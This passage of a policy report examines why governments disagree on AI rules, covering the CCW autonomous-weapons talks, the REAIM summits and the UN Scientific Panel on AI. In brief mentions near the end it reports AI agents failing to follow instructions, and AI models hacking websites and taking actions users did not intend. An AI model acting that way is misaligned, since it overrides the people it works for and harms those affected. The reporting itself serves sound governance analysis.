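An adviser who is right 55 per cent of the time does better than chance, yet the state does just as well by ignoring the advice and refusing every treaty. The 60 per cent threshold depends on the numbers chosen. If a harmful treaty did only as much harm as a sound one did good, any adviser better than a coin toss would be useful. If it did far more harm, the state would need a much better adviser. A little training may therefore make no difference in a negotiation where the possible harm is large.

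If the state's only advice comes from the proposer, and the proposer always calls its treaty sound, the advice doesn't help the state tell a sound treaty from a harmful one. The chance that the treaty is sound stays at one half, signing is still worth −1, and the state refuses. This also hurts a proposer whose treaty is sound, because it has no way to show that.

The proposer does not have to be completely honest to be believed. Suppose it always calls a sound treaty sound but admits the fault in only some of the harmful ones. With the same numbers, the state should sign whatever the proposer recommends as long as the proposer admits the fault in more than a third of its harmful offers. But the state would need some record of the proposer's past honesty to estimate that share, and there is little such record on a new subject such as AI. This is part of the appeal of a neutral adviser such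 as the UN's Scientific Panel.

Unlike in the example, states can amend a treaty, sign with reservations or wait, and no government knows exactly how accurate its adviser is. The example also assumes that a sound treaty would benefit the state. If a sound treaty were worth −2, because the state would have to give up a weapon it wants, the state would lose by signing in every case, and perfect advice would not change its decision to refuse.

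### Refusal out of distrust

Distrust has probably kept some countries from signing at least one AI text. At the third REAIM summit on military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a commitment to 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Sun Malaysia reports that several attendees said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsements, fewer than the more than 50 for the 2023 text and more than 60 for the 2024 text counted by RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

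The hesitant countries seem to have worried about taking sides in a quarrel between allies. Nothing in the reports suggests that they misunderstood the principles, and a technical briefing would have done little to reassure them.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a different kind of distrust at the summit. He said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". Each would be better off if all of them accepted limits, but each fears keeping to them while its adversaries do not. A government in this situation does not know what its rival is doing, and even an adviser who understands AI perfectly cannot tell it without inspections or intelligence.

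### Words that each side reads differently

Negotiators often agree on a phrase because it can mean several things. The CCW talks long centred on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which ThePrint quotes from the March 2026 draft. The final report refers to "control and human judgment", and the parties accepted it by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The states that accepted the wording on human control interpreted it differently. Türkiye stated on the last day that the wording set no new legal standard and should not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said the following week that each state should decide the forms and methods of control. Austria said that humans must always remain in control. Italy noted that humans may exercise control directly or indirectly, and Panama regretted that the report gave no practical guidance on how to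 apply it.

Suppose a commander approves an area and a type of vehicle in the morning, and a drone finds and attacks one in the evening without further approval. Russia's position would let each army decide whether the morning's approval is enough. Austria might well say that it is not. Both governments joined the consensus, and its wording is compatible with either position.

The word "must" caused a similar problem. Türkiye said it understood "must" to refer only to duties a state already has. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the rules protecting civilians, so on its reading some sentences require less of Türkiye than of states that have joined. In another paragraph, some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" might weaken existing obligations, so he deleted the paragraph.

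This is the best-documented mechanism, but the states that used it did so knowingly. Türkiye, for example, asked the UN to publish its interpretation. Some delegations may have gone home believing that the report guaranteed human control over each attack, but it is unknown whether any did. Explanation helped when a word was merely unclear. In den Bosch replaced "substantially" with "material" because he found "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, and he added a clarification where delegations complained that terms had no shared interpretation.

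Without vague wording there would probably have been no report, and delegations as far apart as the United States and Austria called the agreement a basis for further work. The disagreement returned eleven weeks later, when the parties had to decide on the next step. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the new mandate, and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. With that wording, a government that wants a treaty can tell its citizens that work on one has begun, while one that doesn't can say it never agreed to negotiate.

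### Pressure from home

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, a 1988 article by the political scientist Robert Putnam, is the standard account of how domestic politics affects diplomacy. Putnam compares a negotiator to someone playing at two tables at once. At the international table, which he calls Level I, governments try to reach a provisional agreement. At the domestic table, Level II, each negotiator needs the support of whoever can accept or reject that agreement, such as a legislature, ministries, industries or voters.

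A country's "win-set" is Putnam's term for all the agreements that would win enough support at home. Two governments can make a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap. For example, two countries might be bargaining over how many days a company must test a model before release. The first country's legislature would accept anything from 10 to 40 days and the second's anything from 30 to 90, so a deal is possible between 30 and 40 days. If an accident then convinces voters in the second country that 60 days is the minimum, the overlap disappears and the talks fail, although neither negotiator has changed their mind.

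Large win-sets make agreement more likely, but a small one can help in bargaining. A negotiator who can truthfully say that parliament would reject anything over 40 days may push the other side down to 40. Putnam also distinguishes between governments that break an agreement out of self-interest and those that wanted to comply but could not win approval at home.

Public understanding of AI could change these win-sets. Where few people have heard much about AI, voters set few limits, and the companies and armed forces that follow the subject have more influence over the government's position. Where people have heard a lot, they may insist on stricter rules, which makes agreement easier with a cautious partner and harder with a permissive one. Uneven understanding between countries can therefore reduce the overlap between their win-sets. Negotiators may also misjudge what the public in the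 other country would accept, a difficulty Putnam stressed.

The United States shows how much domestic politics can matter. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which over 50 states endorsed (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025, *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*). It also endorsed the first two REAIM texts but, after a change of president, refused the third. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, attributes the reversal to the Trump administration. The wording of the texts had not changed enough to explain the refusal, and there is no sign that voters' views on military AI played a part.

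Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that offers some evidence of what would happen if publics learned more. The researchers varied what respondents read about targeting risks and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in the four countries reacted similarly to the information about risk, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall. The same information might move different publics in the same way without bringing them to the same position.

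Survey answers do not easily turn into pressure on negotiators, however. Before the November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons, the Pope, the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross all called for binding rules, and campaigners had worked on the issue for more than a decade, but the main opponents did not give way.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

A simpler explanation than any of these mechanisms is that governments understand AI well enough and want different things. The CCW talks are a good test because they have lasted long enough for understanding to grow. If ignorance were the main obstacle, delegations should have moved closer to binding rules as they learned more, and the best-informed states should have been the most willing to agree.

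The parties held informal meetings of experts every year from 2014 to 2016 and set up the formal group of government experts in late 2016. The group drafted 11 guiding principles, which the parties adopted in 2019. By December 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) saw a "deeper, shared understanding" of the risks and thought most states were ready to accept limits. The parties still did not agree to draw up new rules. In 2023 they gave the experts three years to formulate the elements of an "instrument", which could mean either a treaty or a voluntary document.

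Delegations clearly learned something over those three years. The experts met formally for 30 days, and the chair held many informal consultations in between. The September 2026 report covers the definition, the application of humanitarian law, the role of human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. The American delegate said the group had long been unable to settle on a definition, partly because the technology was advancing fast and partly because nobody wanted it to cover too much or too little.

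Support for a treaty had also grown. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and a second in 2024 by 166 to 3, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In October 2026, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees backed a call to negotiate an instrument, Anews reports. By early September, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

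The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). On the first day Russia objected to the agenda, and then the United States suggested five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines (KPBS, *Killer robots*, 2026). The talks ended at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

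The compromise gives the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form, which may or may not be binding. Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

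### Interests or ignorance?

The record suggests that states' interests, more than uneven understanding, explain their disagreement over whether the rules should be binding. The states that opposed binding rules included the United States, Russia and Israel, which make autonomous weapons and have more experts on them than almost any other state. Russia told the September meeting that its position was unchanged and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, lists the great powers' motives as innovation, military advantage and preserving their status. Among the 26 countries that spoke most often in March, 13 supported a legal instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a view, so regular participation did not produce agreement.

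The timing supports the same conclusion. By September the parties had agreed on a definition and an account of the human role, the two subjects they had most needed to learn about, but in November they still could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

The consensus rule let a few states block a treaty for everyone. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference, and they would probably have won under majority voting. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the rule to block proposals for a treaty. But a treaty without the main military powers would not restrain them. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving them out of the convention, because it brings together states with different security interests and technological capabilities.

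Some of the obstruction may keep other delegations less informed by limiting the role of outside observers. These include the Red Cross and campaign groups, whose lawyers and technical specialists can help a small delegation that has none. Russia objected to observers at the annual meeting of November 2023, and the parties then held the whole meeting informally and negotiated its outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. Russia did much the same a year later (Varella, 2024, *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*). In November 2026, Russian objections to the rules of procedure again led to formal meetings being cancelled, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), and Stop Killer Robots complained that outsiders could not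 follow many of the discussions.

Ignorance still explains part of the delay. The table separates the main disputes by whether better understanding could have shortened them.

| Dispute | What held it up | Could better understanding have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an autonomous weapon | Changing technology, and fear of covering too much or too little | Yes, in part |
| When a modified weapon needs a new legal review | A hard technical question and little time | Yes |
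| Meaning of control and human judgment | Disagreement about how much freedom armies should keep | Only by exposing the disagreement earlier |
| "Shall" in the draft and "negotiate" in the mandate | Reluctance to move towards legal duties | No |
| The agenda and the presence of observers | Russian objections | No |
| Binding or voluntary rules | Opposition from leading military powers | No, unless it changed how they saw their interests |

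The case for more expertise is clearest in the review of modified weapons. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. A rifle changes little after that, but an autonomous weapon may get new software every month. Armies could hardly review every update, but if they reviewed none, a lawful weapon could gradually become unlawful. Negotiators need to know which updates change how a system chooses its targets and how tests would reveal those changes. France and the United States both named this as unfinished work.

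Uneven understanding is a more doubtful explanation for disputes over the definition. *The Future of Warfare*, from the Lieber Institute at the American military academy West Point, finds that the lack of a clear definition has significantly influenced how states approach the issue. Some states count only systems that no human can control. A government with such a narrow definition could support a ban and give up almost nothing, so it has a reason to defend the definition whatever its technical understanding. Outsiders cannot easily tell an honest technical doubt from a pretext.

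A government's interests also depend on its beliefs, which can be wrong. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, argues that autonomous weapons will spread because criminals and armed groups can buy or build them easily. If American and Russian officials came to believe that an unregulated market would mainly put cheap weapons in their enemies' hands, they might want strict rules out of self-interest. Good evidence on proliferation could do more to persuade them than another seminar on how the weapons work. Both governments have presumably considered the danger already, though, and it has not changed their position so far.

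Better information would not persuade everyone on the other side either. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, objects to letting an algorithm decide who lives and dies, and says that better technology cannot fix this. Proof that autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers do would answer one point made by Russia's critics, but not her objection.

How the next two years are organized could widen the differences in preparation. The United States wants more meeting time each year and subgroups for particular legal or technical questions. Subgroups would suit the problem of modified weapons, but a mission with one disarmament diplomat could not follow several at once. Before the conference, Panama had doubted that repeating the old discussions was worth the cost, and suggested that a group without a mandate to negotiate should meet for no more than five days.

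## Can a shared scientific assessment give every government the same starting point?

A government that cannot judge a proposal on AI for itself could rely on a neutral adviser, and the UN's Scientific Panel is partly meant to be one. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, Guterres promised that it would let all states engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). So far the Panel has given governments a common document to cite, but they still differ in whether they trust it, what they want from it and how much they can do with it.

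### How the Panel works

Panel members assess existing research under Resolution 79/325 and do not run their own experiments. The Secretary-General had to weigh expertise, discipline, region and gender when choosing 40 of more than 2,600 applicants. The UN General Assembly requires both candidates and appointed members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality. Members elect their own co-chairs and brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The current members come from 37 countries. Eight are from Africa, whereas the network of AI safety institutes has one African member.

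The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may report that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI systems, but it may not tell governments to ban them. Bengio defended this rule when he briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a machine-generated record, he said that a panel that made recommendations would quickly become politicised and struggle to stick to the facts.

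The resolution does not explain how the panel's 40 members should settle their disagreements. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed rules and adopted a vague text instead. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The members had to invent their procedures while writing their first report.

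The members formed seven working groups, on subjects from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. They chose their groups but could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. They met in person in Madrid in April and created a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. Before publication, every member could read the whole text and decide whether to sign it, and nobody refused. The report would have recorded any refusal, but a single member could not have stopped publication.

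The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half, and that its figures ran through May (UN Transcripts). More than 30 members were due at the Dialogue the following week, according to the launch press release (United Nations, 2026), so delegates could question them. Shorter thematic briefs are to follow, possibly on child safety, the environment and how well existing AI rules work. The first full annual report is due for the New York session in May 2027.

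Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She reasoned that 40 scientists from different backgrounds work towards a middle position, so the most contested findings need the most evidence to stay in the report. But members can also dispute strong claims about AI's benefits, so the process could just as well have removed those. Readers cannot tell which claims it removed.

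### Military AI falls outside the mandate

The preamble of resolution 79/325 limits both the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. In the UN General Assembly's June 2025 draft, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI, which might have left the Panel free to study weapons on its own initiative. Negotiators extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue in the July draft, and states kept that wording when they adopted the resolution on 26 August. At the June 2026 briefing, Russia insisted on the limit, and Bengio confirmed that the report did not cover military applications.

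The talks on autonomous weapons, the REAIM summits and the informal exchanges in Geneva therefore have no equivalent panel to turn to, although many delegations to the weapons talks depend on the states that build the weapons for facts. The Panel's limit to non-military uses also separates subjects that are hard to keep apart. Bengio said that the report would discuss cyberattacks because criminals and terrorists can carry them out as well as armies. A ministry reading about cyberattacks would get the Panel's view of how a criminal gang could use AI, but not of how a hostile state's cyber command could.

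Some of the Panel's findings could still help military negotiators. The Panel reports that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations is growing. A disarmament diplomat can cite this, but will have to work out alone how far a finding about general-purpose models applies to the software in a drone.

### What the Panel found out about the evidence

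The Panel says that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to act on it. The International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that Bengio also leads, had already used the term in January 2025. Bengio told the Assembly that studies of AI's effects take months or years to carry out and publish, while companies release the technology to huge numbers of people without waiting for the results. Governments that act before the evidence is in may guard against a danger that never appears. He suggested that the stakes should guide whether they act early or wait, since some harms are manageable and others are not.

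The dilemma applies to the Panel's own work. The report's figures end in May 2026, and the next report is due in May 2027. At the pace the Panel cites for software tasks, leading systems would by then be able to complete tasks roughly three to eight times as long. Thematic briefs can fill some of the gap, but Oweke points out that they receive less scientific scrutiny.

Another problem is that developers largely design the safety tests of their own models. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent parties assess, and concludes that assurance about the safety of AI depends largely on "developer goodwill". A panel that only reviews published research cannot look inside a closed model for signs of dishonesty, because that requires the developer's permission.

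Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the Panel criticises developers' self-assessment but relies on evidence from developers, or people close to them, for its claims about what AI can do. The objection has merit, since the main chart in the Panel's report shows scores on three tests compiled by Epoch AI, a research group, and OpenAI paid for the development of one of them, FrontierMath. The scores may well be right, but the Panel does not explain how it accounted for such connections.

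The third weakness matters most for putting governments on an equal footing. The Panel acknowledges that evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from "high-income, English-language contexts", and that economic studies over-represent advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. Its example on employment shows how poorly such findings may transfer between countries. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. If results differ this much between two rich countries, neither result is a good guide for a labour minister in a country where most people work informally.

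At the June briefing, Indonesia asked the Panel to work with researchers in the Global South and add regional case studies. Morocco warned that whole countries had no real data. The Panel cannot fix this by reading more widely if nobody has done the studies. Meanwhile, the poorest governments receive better evidence about other countries than about their own.

A shared report can also spread mistakes. The Panel, citing the UN's trade and development agency, writes that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The figure is the UN advisory body's 2024 count of states that had endorsed none of seven selected documents, and it was already out of date. Anyone who knew the source could have corrected the sentence, but a delegate who had no time to check and trusted the Panel would have repeated it.

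Language creates a further inequality. The page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. A delegate who reads only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish gets the conclusions without the studies and qualifications behind them.

### The International AI Safety Report and the climate panel

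The International AI Safety Report is older than the Panel. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and the 2026 edition appeared in February, shortly before the summit in India. More than 100 experts contributed under Bengio's leadership. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers who commented on drafts, but the writers decided what to include. Like the Panel, the writers make no policy recommendations. They concentrate on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and the available safeguards, whereas the Panel also covers farming, schools, languages and development.

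The two assessments are less independent than their separate origins suggest. They share a chair, and the Panel relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of risks, as Ressa told the British delegate who asked how the two would avoid duplication. Their agreement on a conclusion therefore does not amount to two separate confirmations. For most countries the Panel's main benefit is political, since all 193 UN members had a part in creating it.

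The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role. They help decide what it will study, nominate scientists as authors and comment on drafts. Delegations then meet the authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors can reject changes to the summary that contradict the full report, which governments accept without line-by-line review.

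| | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | Two UN bodies, 1988 |
| Authors | 40 members in a personal capacity | More than 100 experts under one chair | Hundreds of scientists, many of them government nominees |
| Governments' role in the text | None | Their nominees comment on drafts | Review of drafts and line-by-line approval of the summary |
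| Time between main reports | One year | About one year | Six to seven years |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Abilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Climate change, its effects and possible responses |
| Main readers | All UN members and the public | Policymakers, especially at the AI summits | Governments in the UN climate talks |

Line-by-line approval makes governments more committed to an assessment, because a government that has accepted a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss it in a negotiation a year later. Delegates also learn the material, because they have to decide whether they can accept each claim. Officials from small ministries may learn more from a week of questioning the authors than from the published summary.

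Approval takes time, and it lets governments remove inconvenient facts. In 2014 they deleted figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from an IPCC summary, although the material remained in the longer report. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The process would work badly for AI. An IPCC cycle that began when ChatGPT was released in late 2022 would not yet have finished. And because approval needs consensus, the United States, which objects to the Panel's existence, could have held up every report.

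Governments may not stand by an assessment even after they approve it. In October 2018 they approved the summary of an IPCC report on warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report, and the final decision welcomed only its timely completion.

Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the AI Panel, including administrative guidance and more say in nominating experts. Oweke recalls that richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. A possible compromise appeared in May 2025, when the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* suggested that an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. Objectors could then have recorded their disagreement without deleting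 what the scientists wrote.

### Trust in the Panel

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the Panel without a vote, according to its records. Less than six months later, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's 40 members. The US delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", as reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote.

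The United States disputed the UN's right to deal with AI at all, so a more careful report would not answer its objection. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, nevertheless sit on the Panel and signed its report. Ressa told reporters that the Panel's work was usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila" because the Panel refused to prescribe policy. American officials can use the report, but none spoke at the June briefing, where 30 other member states spoke on their own behalf.

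Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, citing reports that he had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Members serve as individuals, but a delegation that distrusts a member's employer may see that as a formality.

Members' ties to companies raise a similar worry. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Excluding them would remove some of the few experts who know how companies build and use these systems. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had set up continuing disclosure of conflicts of interest, confidentiality rules and limits on access to its documents. These measures protect the drafting, but they do not let an outsider check whether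 a member had a conflict.

The Panel lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on technology wealth, as its funders. Tucker and colleagues criticize it for not disclosing the amounts or conditions, or publishing members' declarations of interest. They note that the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. They also want a clear separation between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which is part of the UN's digital technology office and so belongs to a body with its own policies. They stress that none of this is evidence that donors or companies control the Panel.

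In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) made a sharper accusation. It alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the Panel assesses, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A financial tie does not show that a finding is wrong, and the Panel's warnings about concentrated power are hardly favorable to either company. But governments that cannot check the science have to rely on their trust in the scientists, so even harmless undisclosed ties can damage the Panel's credibility with the governments that need it most.

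Critics also object to the report's content. Tucker and colleagues think it gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and too little to the harms of systems already in use, a balance that matches the interests of some prominent members. They ask the Panel to publish how it ranks subjects, set out competing views where members disagree, and state its confidence in each finding. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, criticizes the Panel's definition of AI for leaving out the people who create it. The definition may shape whom governments hold responsible. If a text describes AI only as systems that learn and act, negotiators may more easily overlook the company that chose the training data.

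### Does common evidence produce common ground?

When the Panel first met in March 2026, Guterres told its members that they would help decision-makers move "from competing claims to shared facts", and then to workable solutions (United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Ressa found that the scientists agreed remarkably easily across national lines, and argued that governments could do the same. But Panel members do not have to defend an industry, win an election or follow a government's instructions. They had to agree on what the research shows, while governments also have to agree on who will bear the burdens.

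Governments wanted different things from the Panel. At the June briefing, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". China also wanted practical recommendations. Switzerland said that drafting policy advice was not the Panel's role, and India, which had just aligned itself with the Group's statement, warned the Panel against prescribing policy. The co-chairs replied that recommendations were the governments' job.

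In practice, it is hard to keep scientific assessment separate from policy advice. The Panel's report calls for investment in languages that AI serves badly and suggests that the Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres "may help" countries pool resources. But Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. The Panel had moved from describing a problem to favouring a remedy, and agreement among scientists was no longer enough to settle the question.

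Governments that accept the same evidence can still disagree about what to do, but shared evidence can help them find a deal. Suppose that two countries each face a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 in an AI accident, an expected loss of 5. A joint safety rule would prevent the accident, but it would cost country A 2 and country B, which needs the technology more, 7. The rule would leave A better off by 3 and B worse off by 2, so they would disagree about adopting it. But A could offer B something worth between 2 and 3, such as access to a testing laboratory, and both would gain.

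If B instead believes the chance is only 1 per cent, it expects to lose 6 from the rule, which is more than A would be willing to offer. Common evidence therefore reduces the compensation B needs from 6 to 2, but the two countries still want different things. Common evidence could also lead them to agree that no rule is needed. If both thought the chance was 1 per cent, even A would expect to lose more from the rule than it gained.

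The report's first real test came five days after its release, at the Geneva Dialogue. The Panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue left loss of control over AI out of its areas of emerging agreement, but included other subjects that the Panel had covered. Governments may have used the report selectively, but they might have chosen the same subjects without it, since their submissions, which closed in April, already had similar priorities. It is hard to find a government that publicly changed its position because of the report.

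Incidents seem to have moved governments more than assessments have. On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Beforehand, in an interview for Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said concern had grown because AI models had hacked into websites and taken actions their users had not intended. According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, the appeal by Finland and Norway for control of frontier AI had 32 state signatories by then, up from 20 at its launch in September. The Panel had issued its main warning two months before that launch, but several serious incidents happened in the same period, so nobody can say how much the report contributed.

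The Panel held its second meeting alongside the summit, evidently its second in person after Madrid (WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026)). Reports of the summit do not mention decisions by the Panel. Organisers planned neither a negotiated text nor discussion of military AI, and the United States was expected to send a senior diplomat despite its vote in February. Guterres asked for comparable safety assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). He also called on states to work out within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

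Common terms would let delegations compare one developer's test results with another's, but they would not give a government the staff to act on them. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* cites Gill's figures of about 500 cyber incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Both groups can read the same warning about a new kind of cyberattack, but most low-income governments would have no team to send it to.

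## Do training, regional consultations and exercises close the gap between officials?

Few governments can hire a team of AI specialists, so international organisations and donors try to prepare their existing officials. They run courses, regional consultations and exercises, and in 2025 a start-up gave climate negotiators an AI assistant. Officials have used these occasions to find out where they disagree, and some governments have since written national policies. Organisers rarely test whether officials understand AI better afterwards, so the effect on their understanding is mostly unknown.

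### Five consultations before A Coruña

The best-documented effort concerns military AI. Before the third REAIM summit in February 2026, Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened five regional consultations, with France, Kenya and Pakistan as partners. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran the discussions, as it had for a similar series in 2024. Afina attended all five meetings and summarises them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*.

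| Region | Place | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | Seoul | 20–21 May |
| Europe and North America | Geneva and online | 5 June |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Islamabad | 17–18 June |
| Africa | Nairobi | 27–28 August |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | New York and online | 8–9 December |

Government officials attended throughout, and people from companies, universities, civil society and regional organisations joined them for an exercise and a round table. Afina does not say which states came or how many people took part. The United States and Canada joined the Geneva meeting, and Mexico joined the one for Latin America. Participants in Seoul noted that the Pacific Islands were still underrepresented.

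In every region, officials said that military AI must comply with international law, that governments should reduce its risks, and that companies have to be involved because they make many important design choices. Most of the states expected to buy military AI from abroad rather than build it.

But they worried about different things. Many African states concentrated on armed groups getting hold of the technology. Several states in West Asia and the Middle East were most concerned about AI in nuclear forces and about AI making conventional wars escalate faster. Many Latin American and Caribbean governments wanted international talks to focus mainly on risks. Participants there said states in the region do not fight each other, and that their armies do work such as building airports and helping after natural disasters. The New York consultation therefore also covered policing and border security.

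Governments had been meeting under the title "Responsible AI in the Military Domain" for more than two years, but their officials still disagreed about what "responsible" meant. Some governments, particularly in Latin America and the Caribbean, objected to counting greater lethality among the opportunities that AI offers, because they thought it contradicted the idea of responsible use. Some other states argued that modern warfare makes it a responsible government's duty to adopt military AI, as long as it does so lawfully.

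### Why some states had not signed

The officials also explained why their governments had not endorsed the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024. Several of the reasons were political. Latin America and the Caribbean have long campaigned against nuclear weapons, and some states there feared that mentioning the weapons in the 2024 text would make them seem legitimate. Others thought the documents should have covered unequal access to AI more fully, or saw REAIM as a Western project and preferred to negotiate at the UN.

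Many of the other obstacles were administrative. A few states first saw the 2024 text at the summit, although several ministries at home could have to agree before approving it. Some states had no ministry in charge of military AI, and in others, separate invitations to different ministries caused friction between those ministries. Officials also mentioned visas and the reliance on English.

One reason states gave for not signing points to a lack of preparation. Governments with no national AI policy said this made it hard to endorse an international text, whereas those with a policy found it easier to see whether they agreed. Helping governments write a policy could therefore remove an obstacle. Afina does not count how many states gave each reason, so we can't tell how many more might sign with such help. Many of the states that had not signed kept coming to the consultations, so they probably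 did not lack interest.

### Buying military AI in two months

Each consultation included a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. They played officials of a country in an escalating conflict that had two months to buy three systems:

- electronic warfare equipment that uses AI to disrupt the enemy's radio, infrared and radar signals
- a swarm of stealthy uncrewed vehicles that navigate by themselves and track the enemy's illicit trade
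- software that helps commanders make decisions, including decisions to use force

UNIDIR had written a list of ten safeguards. Participants discussed them in groups, and then each voted for their top three for each system. Some of the safeguards conflict. For example, a buyer that takes over all maintenance can hardly hold the supplier responsible for keeping the system reliable.

The table shows how each region divided its votes on the decision-support software, as percentages. It leaves out three safeguards: regular performance reviews, control over the system's disposal, and a "backdoor" that lets the supplier monitor the system after the sale.

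| Safeguard | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and the Caribbean | West Asia and the Middle East |
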